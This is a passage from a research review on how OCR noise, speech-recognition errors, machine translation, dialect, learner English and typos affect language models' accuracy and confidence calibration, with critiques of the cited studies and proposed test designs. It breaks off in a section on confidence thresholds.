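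In an earlier study, *An Assessment of the Impact of OCR Noise on Language Models*, Todorov and Colavizza (2022) trained pairs of small models from scratch, one on raw scanned text from heritage documents and the other on corrected versions of the same text. They compared which words each model represented as similar in meaning. The results within a pair differed more as scan quality fell, and the differences were larger for BERT models than for simpler ones based on word counts.

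They also report that the raw and corrected versions lined up perfectly in only 17% of the German files, and Piryani and colleagues drew on the same collection. Part of the German loss described above may therefore come from mismatched passages instead of misread letters.

Neither study measured confidence. The most useful confidence figures for scanned documents come from *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026), in which GPT-4o extracted values such as dates, addresses and tax numbers from invoices. About 27% of the values were wrong. The table shows how three measures of confidence performed on 267 test values.

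| Measure | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.705 | 0.245 |
| Stated confidence | 0.692 | 0.163 |
| Sampling agreement, five runs | 0.744 | 0.075 |

With 73% of the values right, an expected calibration error of 0.245 implies a mean token-probability confidence of up to 98%. Kumar attributes this to how easy copying is. If the software has misread a number, a model can copy the error with high token probabilities, because each digit follows naturally from the text before it.

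That is plausible, but the study has no clean copies of the same invoices for comparison. Some of the errors must come from confusing layouts and missing fields, which would also mislead a model on a perfect scan. The figures therefore show that GPT-4o was overconfident on scanned invoices, but not how much of the overconfidence was due to scanning.

### Speech transcripts

A speech recogniser looks for words that match the sound and are likely to follow one another. Its mistakes are therefore usually real words that sound like the right ones, often in a sentence that still makes sense.

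Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions*, compared speech-recognition errors with scanner errors. They transcribed over 1,000 hours of speech with a small recogniser, Whisper-Tiny, trained a language model to imitate its mistakes, and used that model to corrupt 1,000 exam questions from MMLU. To imitate scanner errors, they replaced letters with similarly shaped ones. All three models tested, including ChatGPT-3.5, became less accurate as the word error rate rose, for both kinds of error. At similar word error rates, scanner errors reduced accuracy more.

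Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to tokenization, because a misread letter breaks a word into unfamiliar pieces while a misheard word usually stays whole. This is doubtful as a full explanation, given the earlier finding that scanner errors broke up more tokens than letter swaps but did less damage. The word error rate may also be misleading. Hearing "a" instead of "the" counts as one wrong word, just like hearing "Austria" instead of "Australia", but the first mistake seldom changes the answer.

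In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades*, Jung and Choi (2026) converted 1,500 written Korean questions to speech, added background noise at seven levels, and transcribed the results with Whisper-large-v3. Four models then answered each transcribed question using an error-free written passage. The table gives the average share of exactly correct answers at some of the noise levels.

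| Question | Character error rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0% | 70.9% |
| Speech without noise | 3.2% | 70.1% |
| Speech 5 decibels above the noise | 6.9% | 68.3% |
| Speech and noise equally strong | 11.4% | 66.0% |
| Noise 5 decibels above the speech | 25.8% | 58.1% |
| Noise 10 decibels above the speech | 49.8% | 46.7% |

Even with half the characters wrong, the models still answered almost two-thirds as many questions correctly as they did from the original text. The clean passage probably helped a lot, since it contained the answer and often made clear what the question was about. Jung and Choi also left out questions with digits and used one synthetic voice, so accuracy could be lower with people speaking in a noisy room.

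A small average loss can still hide serious errors. For example, a single wrong Korean character turned "What was the calendar of the Qing dynasty?" into "What was the calendar of the first dynasty?" Jung and Choi found 1,206 transcripts with exactly one wrong character, and Qwen2.5-7B answered 53.4% of them correctly, compared with 72.9% on the original text of the full set. The difference of about 20 points is only a rough guide, because Jung and Choi do not report the model's accuracy on clean versions of those 1,206 questions.

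Jung and Choi also tried adding a note that the question came from a speech recogniser and might contain errors, and asking the model to infer what the speaker meant. Averaged over the noisy conditions, this note, which didn't identify the words that might be wrong, changed accuracy by between −3.5 and +0.6 points.

Some newer models take sound as input and need no transcript. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which is built on the same language model as Qwen2.5-7B, beat the combination of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B by 3.8 points on clean speech and 9.9 points in the worst noise. But the audio model was already better at the task, scoring 76.1% on clean speech when the text model scored 72.9% on the original written questions. The benefit of avoiding transcription errors is therefore closer to the 6 points by which the audio model's lead grew between clean speech and the worst noise.

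Audio models also make invisible errors. In an example from *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), a model correctly identified the type of request but replaced "rap" with "rock". This kind of mistake is even harder for a user to trace because there is no transcript to inspect.

The speech studies above report accuracy but not confidence. No published study seems to compare a language model's confidence on written questions with its confidence on noisy transcripts of them. The confidence of audio models has also received little attention, according to *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs* (2026). In that study, removing the recording made uncertainty measures much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and removing the question hurt them less. These measures therefore depend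 on the sound. To find out whether confidence falls enough in noise to match the drop in accuracy, a tester would have to degrade the recordings step by step and measure both.

### Machine-translated text

Translation systems produce fluent sentences even when they get the original's meaning wrong. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples from test questions that a model answered correctly in English but not in translation.

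| English | Translation | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | French "Faux" | a moral judgement became a factual one |
| "shorter distance" | Danish "kortere tid" | a stopping distance became a stopping time |
| "feet" | Slovenian "metra" | the unit changed, so the calculation no longer worked |

Each translation is a correctly spelt, ordinary expression. Someone who saw only the French question would have no reason to suspect "Faux".

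Thellmann and colleagues studied five English question sets that the translation service DeepL translated into other European languages. They used language models and a specialised program to mark translation errors, then estimated how much these errors lowered accuracy. They controlled for faults in the English originals and for whether the model could answer the original question. Translation errors were associated with a drop in accuracy of about 6 to 8 points, or 6 to 11 points on questions that the model answered correctly in English.

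The estimate depends on how well the programs found the errors. Professional translators checked 225 of the items, and the best program, GPT-5.2, found only 44% of the passages they marked. If many faulty translations were counted as sound, the true effect is probably larger.

Some translated tests are much worse. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) found that less than 10% of the machine-translated MMLU items it sampled in Icelandic were valid, though by its own account the sample was small and the agreement between its reviewers was questionable. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) describes a translation of MMLU in which questions and answers were translated separately, so in Ukrainian they no longer fitted together grammatically.

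Unlike these studies, *MlingConf* (2024) measured confidence, using question sets translated from English into Japanese, Chinese, French and Thai. On questions that did not depend on a particular language, models were significantly better calibrated in English. But the comparison cannot show whether any poor calibration in Thai, for example, came from poor translation or from the model having seen little Thai in training.

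### Separating translation errors from weakness in a language

Tests with human translations largely rule out the first explanation. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models from eight families on human-translated questions, including a version of MMLU in 15 languages. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | ECE, English | ECE, other languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages |
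|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.121 | 0.137 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.158 | 0.212 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Aya | 0.207 | 0.268 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Mistral | 0.239 | 0.342 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Olmo3 | 0.287 | 0.272 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3 | 0.046 | 0.231 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Outside English, all eight models were worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, and all but Olmo3 were also worse calibrated. Weakness in a language can therefore cause poor calibration even when the translation is good. This weakness does not always cause overconfidence. Aya was overconfident in every language, but Llama 3 was underconfident outside English.

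The Llama 3 figures need some caution because those for Chinese appear inconsistent. In Chinese, the model got 23.1% of the questions right, with an ECE of 0.419. Its AUROC was 0.51, so its confidence was almost unrelated to whether it was right. These results imply a Brier score of at least about 0.231 × 0.769 + 0.419², or 0.35, but the published score is 0.196. The ECE and Brier score may have been calculated from different versions of the confidence, such as the raw and normalised probabilities described earlier. Aya's figures don't have this problem, so the general pattern does not depend on Llama 3.

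*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) tested 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters on professionally translated questions in seven languages. Calibration was best in English, although the difference from French was not statistically significant. Models are also less accurate outside English, and harder questions tend to widen the gap between confidence and accuracy. But language was still associated with calibration after the study controlled for accuracy, so difficulty alone does not explain the differences between languages.

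They also found that, on multiple-choice questions, token probability was the best-calibrated measure of confidence, followed by sampling agreement, while confidence stated as a number was the worst. That order may not hold for free-text answers, where mean token probability was less well calibrated than the confidence models expressed in words such as "probably".

To measure the effect of translation errors on their own, a tester needs three versions of each question: the English original, a professional translation and a machine translation into the same language. If $G$ is the overconfidence gap, then

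$$G_{\text{machine}} - G_{\text{English}} = (G_{\text{professional}} - G_{\text{English}}) + (G_{\text{machine}} - G_{\text{professional}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of the language, and the second is the effect of the translation errors. No published study seems to have made this comparison.

Many systems translate in the other direction. A user asks in Thai, a program translates the question into English, and the model answers the English question. Models are usually best calibrated in English, so the model's weakness in Thai matters less, but translation errors remain. A test of such a system should start from questions written in Thai and compare their machine translations with professional ones.

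### What the text can reveal

Software can find many scanner errors without access to the original page. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes OCRerrcr, a 400-million-parameter model trained on about 1,000 documents with hand-marked errors. It marks the tokens that are probably wrong, which gives an estimate of the document's error rate. A large language model should be able to detect the same signs of error, but it may not use them. For example, LLaDA's hidden states separated misspelt problems from clean ones almost perfectly, but its confidence hardly changed.

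When transcription errors leave normal-looking text, even a well-calibrated confidence score cannot show which answers to check. Suppose a speech recogniser gets the key name wrong in one question out of 20. The model has a 95% chance of answering correctly if the name is right and no chance if it is wrong. If all the transcripts look normal, a model that accounts for the recogniser's error rate should report 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, confidence for every question. That is well calibrated overall, but the questions with the wrong name get the same score as the others.

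The recogniser may have more information. It might have been 99% sure of one name and only 55% sure of another. If $r$ is the chance that the transcript is right, $c$ the model's chance of being right when it is, and $w$ its chance of being right anyway when the transcript is wrong, the overall chance is

$$c_{\text{total}} = r\,c + (1-r)\,w$$

With $c = 0.95$ and $w = 0$, the first question gets 94% and the second gets 52%, and a person can check the second. The two questions may look equally normal as text, so this difference has to come from the recogniser.

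Scanning, transcription and machine translation can each produce individual errors that readers can spot without the original and others that they can't. "Fence" is a real word, and a misread price can still look like a valid price. In the study by Thellmann and colleagues, one English test question said "terrestrial plants" instead of "planets", and the German translation repeated the mistake as "terrestrische Pflanzen". A tester could therefore have people mark the errors they can spot without the original, then report the model's confidence separately for the errors they spotted and those they missed.

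### How good is the recogniser's own confidence?

Passing on a recogniser's confidence helps only if that confidence is informative. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (Huo, Zhang and Tang, 2025) tested a medium-sized Whisper model on 400 sentences at 29 noise levels. Recognition worsened rapidly once the noise was stronger than the speech, but calibration stayed fairly stable until the noise was 5 to 10 decibels stronger, so Whisper's confidence fell roughly in step with its accuracy over a moderate range of noise.

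Across the noisiest conditions, 11.1% of all tokens were wrong even though Whisper had given them a confidence above 0.7, compared with 5.0% in mild noise. Lowering the confidence of suspicious tokens reduced the share of these confident errors from 11.1% to 6.6% and the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.086 to 0.036, but hardly made it easier to separate right tokens from wrong ones. These figures exclude transcripts that were obvious hallucinations, so Whisper's performance in practice may be worse.

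Recogniser confidence is a useful but limited way to find individual wrong words. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025) found that about half of the words with low confidence were wrong, and that about half of all errors went undetected. On seven long Russian recordings, *Pisets* (Bondarenko, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) found that marking the least certain 5% of Whisper's words caught 35% of the errors. The 35% figure does not count words that Whisper left out, which this method cannot catch because a missing word, such as "not", has no confidence score.

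A score of 0.8 from one recogniser may also mean something quite different from the same score from another. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) found large differences between two recognisers' scores, which also varied with the speaker's emotion and the length of the utterance. The tester should therefore calibrate the scores before using them in the formula above.

The rough equivalent for translation is quality estimation, which looks for errors by comparing the translation with its source. xCOMET-XXL, a program built for this, found 32% of the passages that the professional translators had marked, fewer than GPT-5.2 did. No one seems to have published a test that gives such scores to a model answering the translated question.

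### Tests of passing confidence on

*Mitigating Noisy Inputs for Question Answering* (2019) gave a neural network the transcribed words of spoken quiz questions along with the speech recogniser's confidence scores, and the network's accuracy improved. That network had learned from examples to use the scores, but a general language model may not be able to use them when they appear as a list of numbers in its prompt.

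*Leveraging Large Language Models for Exploiting ASR Uncertainty* (2023) gave language models several possible transcripts of each recording instead of one. With prompting alone, the extra transcripts did not clearly help the models recognise what a speaker wanted. The models improved significantly after fine-tuning on these sets of transcripts.

Kumar kept the scanner's information outside the language model and trained a separate classifier to predict which invoice values were right.

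| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean token probability, no training | 0.705 |
| Classifier using token probabilities and entropy | 0.880 |
| Classifier using OCR information | 0.896 |
| Classifier using all 40 signals | 0.928 |

The results are weaker evidence than they appear for Kumar's conclusion that OCR information is a better guide than the model's own probabilities. Training a classifier on token probabilities and entropy produced most of the improvement. Using OCR information instead added only 0.016, which is too small to mean much with 267 test values. The two most important OCR signals also seem, from their definitions, to measure how closely the extracted value matched the OCR text rather than the OCR software's confidence in its reading.

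Kumar also reports 99.1% accuracy after sending the least certain 20% of values to a person. That cannot be right, because only 73.3% of all the values were correct. Even if every value sent to the person was wrong, only 73.3 / 80, or about 92%, of the remaining values would be correct.

In another case, OCR confidence did not help predict errors. *LLM-supported document separation for printed reviews from zbMATH Open* (2026) used a language model to split scanned pages into separate mathematical reviews. Of the 18 documents with errors, 8 were on pages with above-average OCR confidence, and only one of the 10 documents on the lowest-confidence pages had an error. Misread letters had little effect, probably because finding where a review begins depends more on layout than on single letters. OCR confidence is useful only if it concerns the part of the text that the answer depends on. Even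 here, 18 errors are too few to rule out a weak relationship.

One way to handle this is to answer the question once for each likely transcript and weight the answers by the recogniser's probabilities:

$$P(a \mid \text{audio}) = \sum_k P(x_k \mid \text{audio})\,P(a \mid x_k)$$

Here $x_k$ is one possible transcript and $a$ is an answer. Suppose the recogniser gives "Qing dynasty" 55% and "first dynasty" 45%, the two questions have different answers, and the model gives each answer 95% confidence. The confidence in the Qing dynasty answer is then 52%. If the two transcripts differ only in "a" and "the", both lead to the same answer and the confidence stays at 95%. Uncertainty about words that don't affect the answer therefore doesn't lower the confidence. The method requires several runs of the model, and it fails if none of the transcripts contains the correct words.

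Jung and Choi's design would be a good basis for testing this, because the original questions are known and the tester can increase the noise in steps. The tester would measure the overconfidence gap and AUROC with the best transcript alone, with the recogniser's confidence beside each word, and with the weighted answers. A further version should shuffle the confidence scores among the words. If the shuffled scores improve calibration as much as the real ones, the model is reacting only to a general sign of doubt, as it might to a warning in the prompt. A higher AUROC with the real scores than with the shuffled ones would show that the model can use them to identify which answers are more likely to be wrong.

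## Comparing writers: dialect speakers, language learners and social media users

Somebody who writes "finna" for "about to" has usually written what they meant, unlike a scanner that misreads "sense" as "fence". The word belongs to African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. "He don't take no breaks" follows the grammar of AAVE, in which the second negative reinforces the first. Social media users also shorten and respell words on purpose. Language learners do make errors, but many of these come from their first language, so the same ones recur.

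Random typos produce thousands of different strings, most of them rare. A dialect spelling recurs in the same form, so a model may have seen it often in training and have no trouble with it. But if the model does misread it, it will probably do so repeatedly, and the wrong answers will all go to the people who write that way. Dialect text also has no clean original to restore, so to measure its effect, a tester needs a standard English version of the question with the same meaning.

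### Calibration within a group

Let $g=1$ if a question comes from a member of some group. A model is calibrated within that group if

$$\Pr(C=1 \mid S=t,\; g=1)=t$$

for every $t$, where $S$ is again the confidence and $C=1$ a right answer. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) uses the term multicalibration for a score that meets this condition in several groups at once. The groups may overlap, as they do for a learner who also writes on social media.

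Ordinary calibration is averaged over all writers, so it can hide large errors for a small group. In this invented example, a model gives every answer 80% confidence.

| Writers | Questions | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 900 | 82% | −2 points |
| Dialect | 100 | 62% | +18 points |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 80% | 0 |

The ECE over all the questions is zero. The overall gap is the average of the group gaps, weighted by size, so the majority's two points of underconfidence cancel out the minority's 18 points of overconfidence (0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 18 = 0).

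*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) measures the error within a group by squaring the difference at each level of confidence and averaging:

$$\sum_t \Pr(S=t \mid g=1)\,\bigl(t-\Pr(C=1 \mid S=t,\,g=1)\bigr)^2$$

In the example this is 0.032 for the dialect writers and 0.0004 for the others.

A test that samples users in proportion to their numbers will have too few questions from small groups. With 100 questions, the dialect writers' accuracy of 62% has a margin of error of more than 9 points. Reducing that to 5 points takes about 360 questions, however small the group's share of users. It therefore makes sense to collect roughly equal numbers of questions from each group.

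Language models are not always more overconfident in languages other than English. In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026), a 70B Llama model judged the difficulty of texts more accurately in French than in English (94.7% against 88.7%), but its average stated confidence was lower in French (7.6 out of 9 against 8.0). *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found the opposite problem in GPT-4o. When the model worded its answers with great certainty, 18% of those in Mandarin were wrong, compared with 11% of those in English.

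### Matching questions by difficulty

If dialect speakers and other people ask a model about different topics, a difference in calibration may come from the topics. Giving both groups the same questions solves this problem, but the model may still get more of the dialect versions wrong. In that case, the hard-easy effect (greater overconfidence on harder questions) can by itself widen the gap between confidence and accuracy. The tester then cannot tell whether the confidence score works worse for dialect or equally badly on any hard question.

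Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested language models on questions in English and 16 African languages. The main test set contains 500 MMLU exam questions, translated by professionals into each African language. Seven models answered them, and each model's confidence was the normalised probability of the letter it chose. The models got about half as many questions right in the African languages as in English, and the AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.82 in English.

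Grimbly then compared the African questions with different English ones. He measured difficulty by how many of up to 5,226 other models had got the English question wrong.

| English answers in the comparison | AUROC, African languages minus English |
|---|---|
| All | −0.216 |
| Right answers removed at random until accuracy matches | about −0.22 |
| Only the hardest questions, until accuracy matches | close to 0 |
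| Questions compared within ten levels of difficulty | −0.116 to −0.196 |

Removing right answers at random makes no difference, because the remaining ones have the same spread of confidence. Keeping only the hardest questions almost eliminates the gap, because confidence in English also separates right from wrong answers poorly on those questions. On the hardest tenth, the English AUROC was 0.54.

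However, that comparison is between hard English questions and African-language questions of every difficulty. A score that gets its AUROC by separating easy questions from hard ones cannot do so when all the questions are hard. With the same hard questions in both languages, a small gap of 0.046 in favour of English remained. A fairer method is to compare questions within each level of difficulty, which left between 54% and 91% of the original gap, depending on how Grimbly scored difficulty and weighted the levels.

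Grimbly concludes that the data cannot show whether the remaining gap comes from a weaker confidence score in African languages or from harder questions. At almost every level of difficulty, the models got fewer African questions right, and the AUROC gap was largest where the accuracy gap was largest. Difficulty in English was also a poor guide to difficulty in the African languages, with a correlation of only 0.35 between accuracy on the same questions.

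The choice of questions can change whether a model appears better calibrated in English or in the African languages. ECE in the African languages was 0.19 higher than on all the English questions, but 0.09 lower than on the hardest English ones. A study of any two groups should therefore report both the raw gap and the gap at equal difficulty. Users experience the raw gap, whatever its cause. To keep its error rate as low as in English, a model could answer only 7.6% of the questions in the African languages.

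### Dialect speakers

The best evidence on accuracy comes from ReDial, a set of 1,216 paired questions introduced in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 AAVE speakers to rewrite questions on programming, maths, logic and planning into AAVE. Other AAVE speakers checked that the rewrites sounded natural, and people who do not speak AAVE checked that they kept all the essential information. The table shows some of the results when models answered directly.

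| Model | Standard English | AAVE | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 89.2% | 86.6% | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% | 11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3% | 59.9% | 6.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.9% | 48.0% | 0.9 |

Average accuracy across all the models fell from 59.7% to 52.9%. GPT-4o's large loss came mostly from the planning problems, where its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. When it reasoned step by step, it lost only about 4 points over the whole set. All the models are from 2024. GPT-o1, the only reasoning model among them, had a small loss, which suggests that current models may lose less.

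To compare dialect with misspelling, Lin and colleagues added random errors to the standard questions until the text was as unpredictable to the models as the AAVE versions, measured by perplexity. The two larger models in this test did worse on AAVE than on the misspelt text. The researchers then changed only the grammar of the standard questions, using rules that linguists have described for AAVE. Accuracy fell as they applied more of the rules, but never as far as it did on the human-written AAVE versions.

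Phrasing seems to account for some of the remainder. For example, one writer replaced "encode the answer" with "wrap it up". GPT-4o lost more accuracy on questions with more of these typical AAVE words and phrases. But some of the losses may be a poor measure of understanding. GPT-4o treated "you gon' write a python function", followed by a name, as a general remark instead of an instruction to use that name. A program with the wrong function name fails an automatic test even if its logic is right.

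In *Lost in the Request* (2026), dialect grammar also made AI agents worse at finding and handling emails on all three benchmarks. A language model wrote the isolated slips used for comparison, and the dialect versions were a deliberate worst case that used every possible dialect feature at once.

Neither study measured confidence, but Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) did so for Indian English in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*. They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each label, and expected its calibration to be worse on dialect. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was lower on the Indian English task, at 0.063, than the median of 0.157 on seven other tasks that used single utterances. With 266 items spread over 15 bins, a perfectly calibrated model would probably score about 0.05 by chance, so Jev's score was close to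 the best that could be expected.

The other models were much less well calibrated on the same test of Indian English, with ECEs of 0.181 or higher. Claude Opus 5, the best-calibrated model in the study, had a median ECE of 0.066 over all 15 main tasks, so its ECE on the dialect task was at least 2.7 times its median. Although Jev expressed its confidence in probabilities and Claude in words, each model's dialect result can be compared with its own results on other tasks.

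The task also limits the conclusion. The models had to name the feature of Indian English in a sentence, which is a linguist's task. A model can be good at this and still misjudge its answers to questions from Indian users. There were also no standard English versions of the sentences, so nobody can separate the effect of the dialect from the difficulty of the task. On accuracy, *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models were consistently worse at guessing a missing word in Indian English conversations than in American ones.

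Dialect can also change a model's probabilities when there is no right answer. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 tweets in AAVE, each paired with a standard English version. Models rated every tweet from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. They gave AAVE tweets worse ratings, especially when both versions were shown together. The study also compared the probability of each rating, which can reveal a difference even if the model picks the same number for both tweets.

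These results are evidence of prejudice in the models, but not of poor calibration, because no tweet has a correct intelligence score. They are still a reason to test calibration on AAVE. If dialect changes the probabilities a model assigns to trait ratings, it may also change the probabilities it assigns to answers, in ways unrelated to whether the answers are right.

### Language learners

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested which features of learners' English affect models' responses. They had a model translate Chinese users' chatbot requests into English at four levels of skill, set separately for content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and "mechanics" (spelling, punctuation, capitals and layout). Then 34 models responded to 5,000 of these prompts, and another model rated the responses from 1 to 5.

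Raising one of these skills by one level improved the rating by 0.04 to 0.14 points. For comparison, a model with ten times as many parameters scored about 0.21 points higher. Content and mechanics mattered more than vocabulary and grammar. In a second analysis, which compared different prompts with similar meanings, better mechanics and vocabulary still helped, but better grammar was associated with slightly worse responses.

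Zhou, Lin and Jurgens conclude that surface mistakes matter less than vocabulary and the way a prompt develops its ideas. Their results on style fit this conclusion, since the models copied poor organisation and plain vocabulary from the prompts but not the spelling mistakes. Their results on quality fit it less well, because mechanics was one of the two strongest influences. Mechanics includes punctuation and layout as well as spelling, so the separate effect of spelling is unknown. The prompts came from a language model told to write badly, so they may not contain the mistakes that Chinese speakers make.

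Information about the writer can affect a model's answers, as can the writing itself. Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024), in *Native Design Bias*, collected prompts and annotations from 124 people and found that models gave worse answers to non-native speakers of English. The answers were worse still when the model had information that the writer was not a native speaker. Correcting the spelling would not remove this further drop in quality.

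Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, measured how identity information affects confidence, though they varied the patient's identity, not the writer's. They added one sentence to each of 2,364 medical exam questions and measured confidence from the spread of ten sampled answers. When the sentence described the patient as homosexual, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell by 3.05 points, but its confidence fell by only 0.13. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell by 2.6 points and its confidence by 3.4, which was more than enough to reflect the drop in accuracy.

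In the control condition, describing the patient as heterosexual lowered GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy by 1.4 points, so nearly half of the model's loss may come from adding any sentence of this kind. A study that tells a model about a writer's first language needs a comparable neutral sentence as a control.

Only automatic grading has direct measures of uncertainty on learners' own texts. *Beyond the Score* (2025) graded essays from language-proficiency tests with conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible scores instead of a single one. The sets were meant to contain the true score for at least 90% of essays, and they did so in every dataset.

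However, the guarantee is an average over all essays. If a minority wrote a tenth of the essays, the sets could contain the true score for only 72% of that group's essays and 92% of the rest, and the overall figure would still be 90%. An exam board would need to check the figure separately for each first language and skill level.

Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, had Qwen 2.5-72B mark short science answers as correct or incorrect ten times each. At the strictest setting, which in effect accepted a mark only if all ten runs agreed, the model marked 85.6% of the answers and was right on 81.1% of those. Typos and simulated scanner errors lowered its accuracy, but the study does not report whether the ten runs agreed less often on those answers. It also has no information on which students were language learners.

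### Social media users

Research on social media has looked mainly at whether software wrongly flags posts as abusive. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), one older classifier marked almost 18% of tweets in language typical of Black users as abusive, compared with 8% of tweets in language typical of white users. Those tweets had no human labels, so the study could not measure how many of the flags were wrong.

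More recent work measures confidence but groups posts by whom they attack, not by who wrote them. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) found that stated confidence separated right from wrong labels well for a GLM model (AUROC 0.925) and less well for MiniMax (0.778). MiniMax's stated confidence was at least 0.9 on 84% of its errors. A classifier could have the same average confidence for every target and still be badly overconfident about posts by AAVE speakers.

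Sometimes the right label depends on the writer. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) studied slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves. Annotators from these communities made different decisions about flagging a post depending on whether they assumed its author belonged to the group. The study compared the share of annotators who would flag each post with the score from Perspective API, an automatic moderation service. The size of the mismatch varied by slur.

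If a post doesn't show whether its author is a member or an outsider, its score should reflect both possibilities. Suppose that 90% of annotators would flag the post if an outsider wrote it and 20% if a member did, and that half of the people who write such posts are members. The best score is 55%, which is calibrated over all authors but 35 points too high for members and 35 points too low for outsiders. Changing the score can't fix both errors without some evidence about who wrote the post.

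### Typos in messages to a doctor

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested whether the way patients write changes the medical advice they get. They altered about 200 patient messages, changing features such as spelling, spacing, capitals or tone while trying to keep the medical facts the same. Typos and extra spaces represented the writing of patients with limited English or little experience with computers. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model then answered each message three times.

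The next table shows how often the advice on whether to manage at home changed, and how often it wrongly changed to home care for someone who needed more care. Both figures are percentage points above the variation found by asking about the original message again.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Wrongly changed to home care |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
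| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| Hesitant wording | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Dramatic wording | 12.9 | 5.9 |

Typos made the advice less consistent but didn't clearly lead the models to recommend less medical care. Dramatic wording changed the advice almost twice as often, but this comparison makes typos look less disruptive than they may be relative to dramatic wording. A simple program added the typos, while a small language model rewrote the messages in a dramatic tone and may have altered some of the medical content.

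The same noise can also affect groups differently. After the researchers added extra spaces to patients' messages, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients. A test that adds the same noise to every message should therefore report results by group.

In a second test, on 1,333 written cases, typos lowered the accuracy of the models' diagnoses by 7.0 points. Every other change, including swapping the patient's gender, lowered it by 5 to 9 points. Such different changes seem unlikely to lower accuracy by such similar amounts, so part of the loss may come from something all the altered versions had in common.

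Doctors may also react to style, so they are a useful baseline. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) gave altered cases to clinicians and models, and the models changed their treatment advice more often than the clinicians did. Neither medical study measured confidence. Gourabathina and colleagues could estimate it from their existing data by checking whether the three answers to each message agree less often when the message contains typos.

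### Where confidence data are missing

| Writers | Accuracy or quality of answers | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers of African languages | Grimbly | measured on the same questions as in English |
| Indian English speakers | Ibrahim and Zaki | measured on naming dialect features only |
| AAVE speakers | Lin and colleagues | no measurement against right answers |
| Language learners | Zhou, Lin and Jurgens; Reusens and colleagues | measured in essay grading, not on learners' questions |
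| Social media users | *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* | measured by target of abuse, not by writer |
| Patients who make typos | Gourabathina and colleagues, simulated | no measurement |

The missing data on AAVE would be the easiest to collect, because ReDial already contains the paired questions and their answers. A tester could record the model's confidence on three versions of each question: standard English, AAVE, and standard English with enough typos to lower accuracy as much as AAVE does. If overconfidence grows equally with AAVE and typos, the added difficulty is enough to explain it. If it grows more with AAVE, the model's confidence falls less when dialect lowers accuracy than when typos do. By the earlier planning figures, 1,216 questions are enough to detect a difference of about 5 points between the AAVE and typo versions.

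## Setting a confidence threshold that holds on noisy text

Software that sends uncertain answers to a person needs a confidence threshold to decide which answers to send. In UiPath's *Selecting label confidence thresholds*, for example, software acts on a label for a customer's email only if the label's confidence reaches the threshold. Moveworks' *Configure Model Configurations* describes a report that shows customers how accurate Moveworks' predictions are at each threshold, and recommends choosing one where more than 90% are right. The report's accuracy figures come from past messages and may not hold for messages with more typos.

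### How a small loss breaks the target

Suppose a company wants 95% of accepted answers to be right. It tests its model on 1,000 clean messages and picks a threshold that accepts 900 answers, of which 864 are right. Typos then turn 14 of those right answers into wrong ones.

| Messages | Accepted | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 900 | 864 | 96.0% |
| With typos, confidence unchanged | 900 | 850 | 94.4% |
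| With typos, the 14 new errors fall below the threshold | 886 | 850 | 95.9% |

The typos lowered accuracy over all 1,000 messages by only 1.4 points, but that is enough to miss the target unless the model's confidence drops on the answers that the typos made wrong.

The slack is the accuracy that accepted answers can lose before they miss the target:

$$\text{slack}(\tau) = \theta(\tau) - \alpha$$

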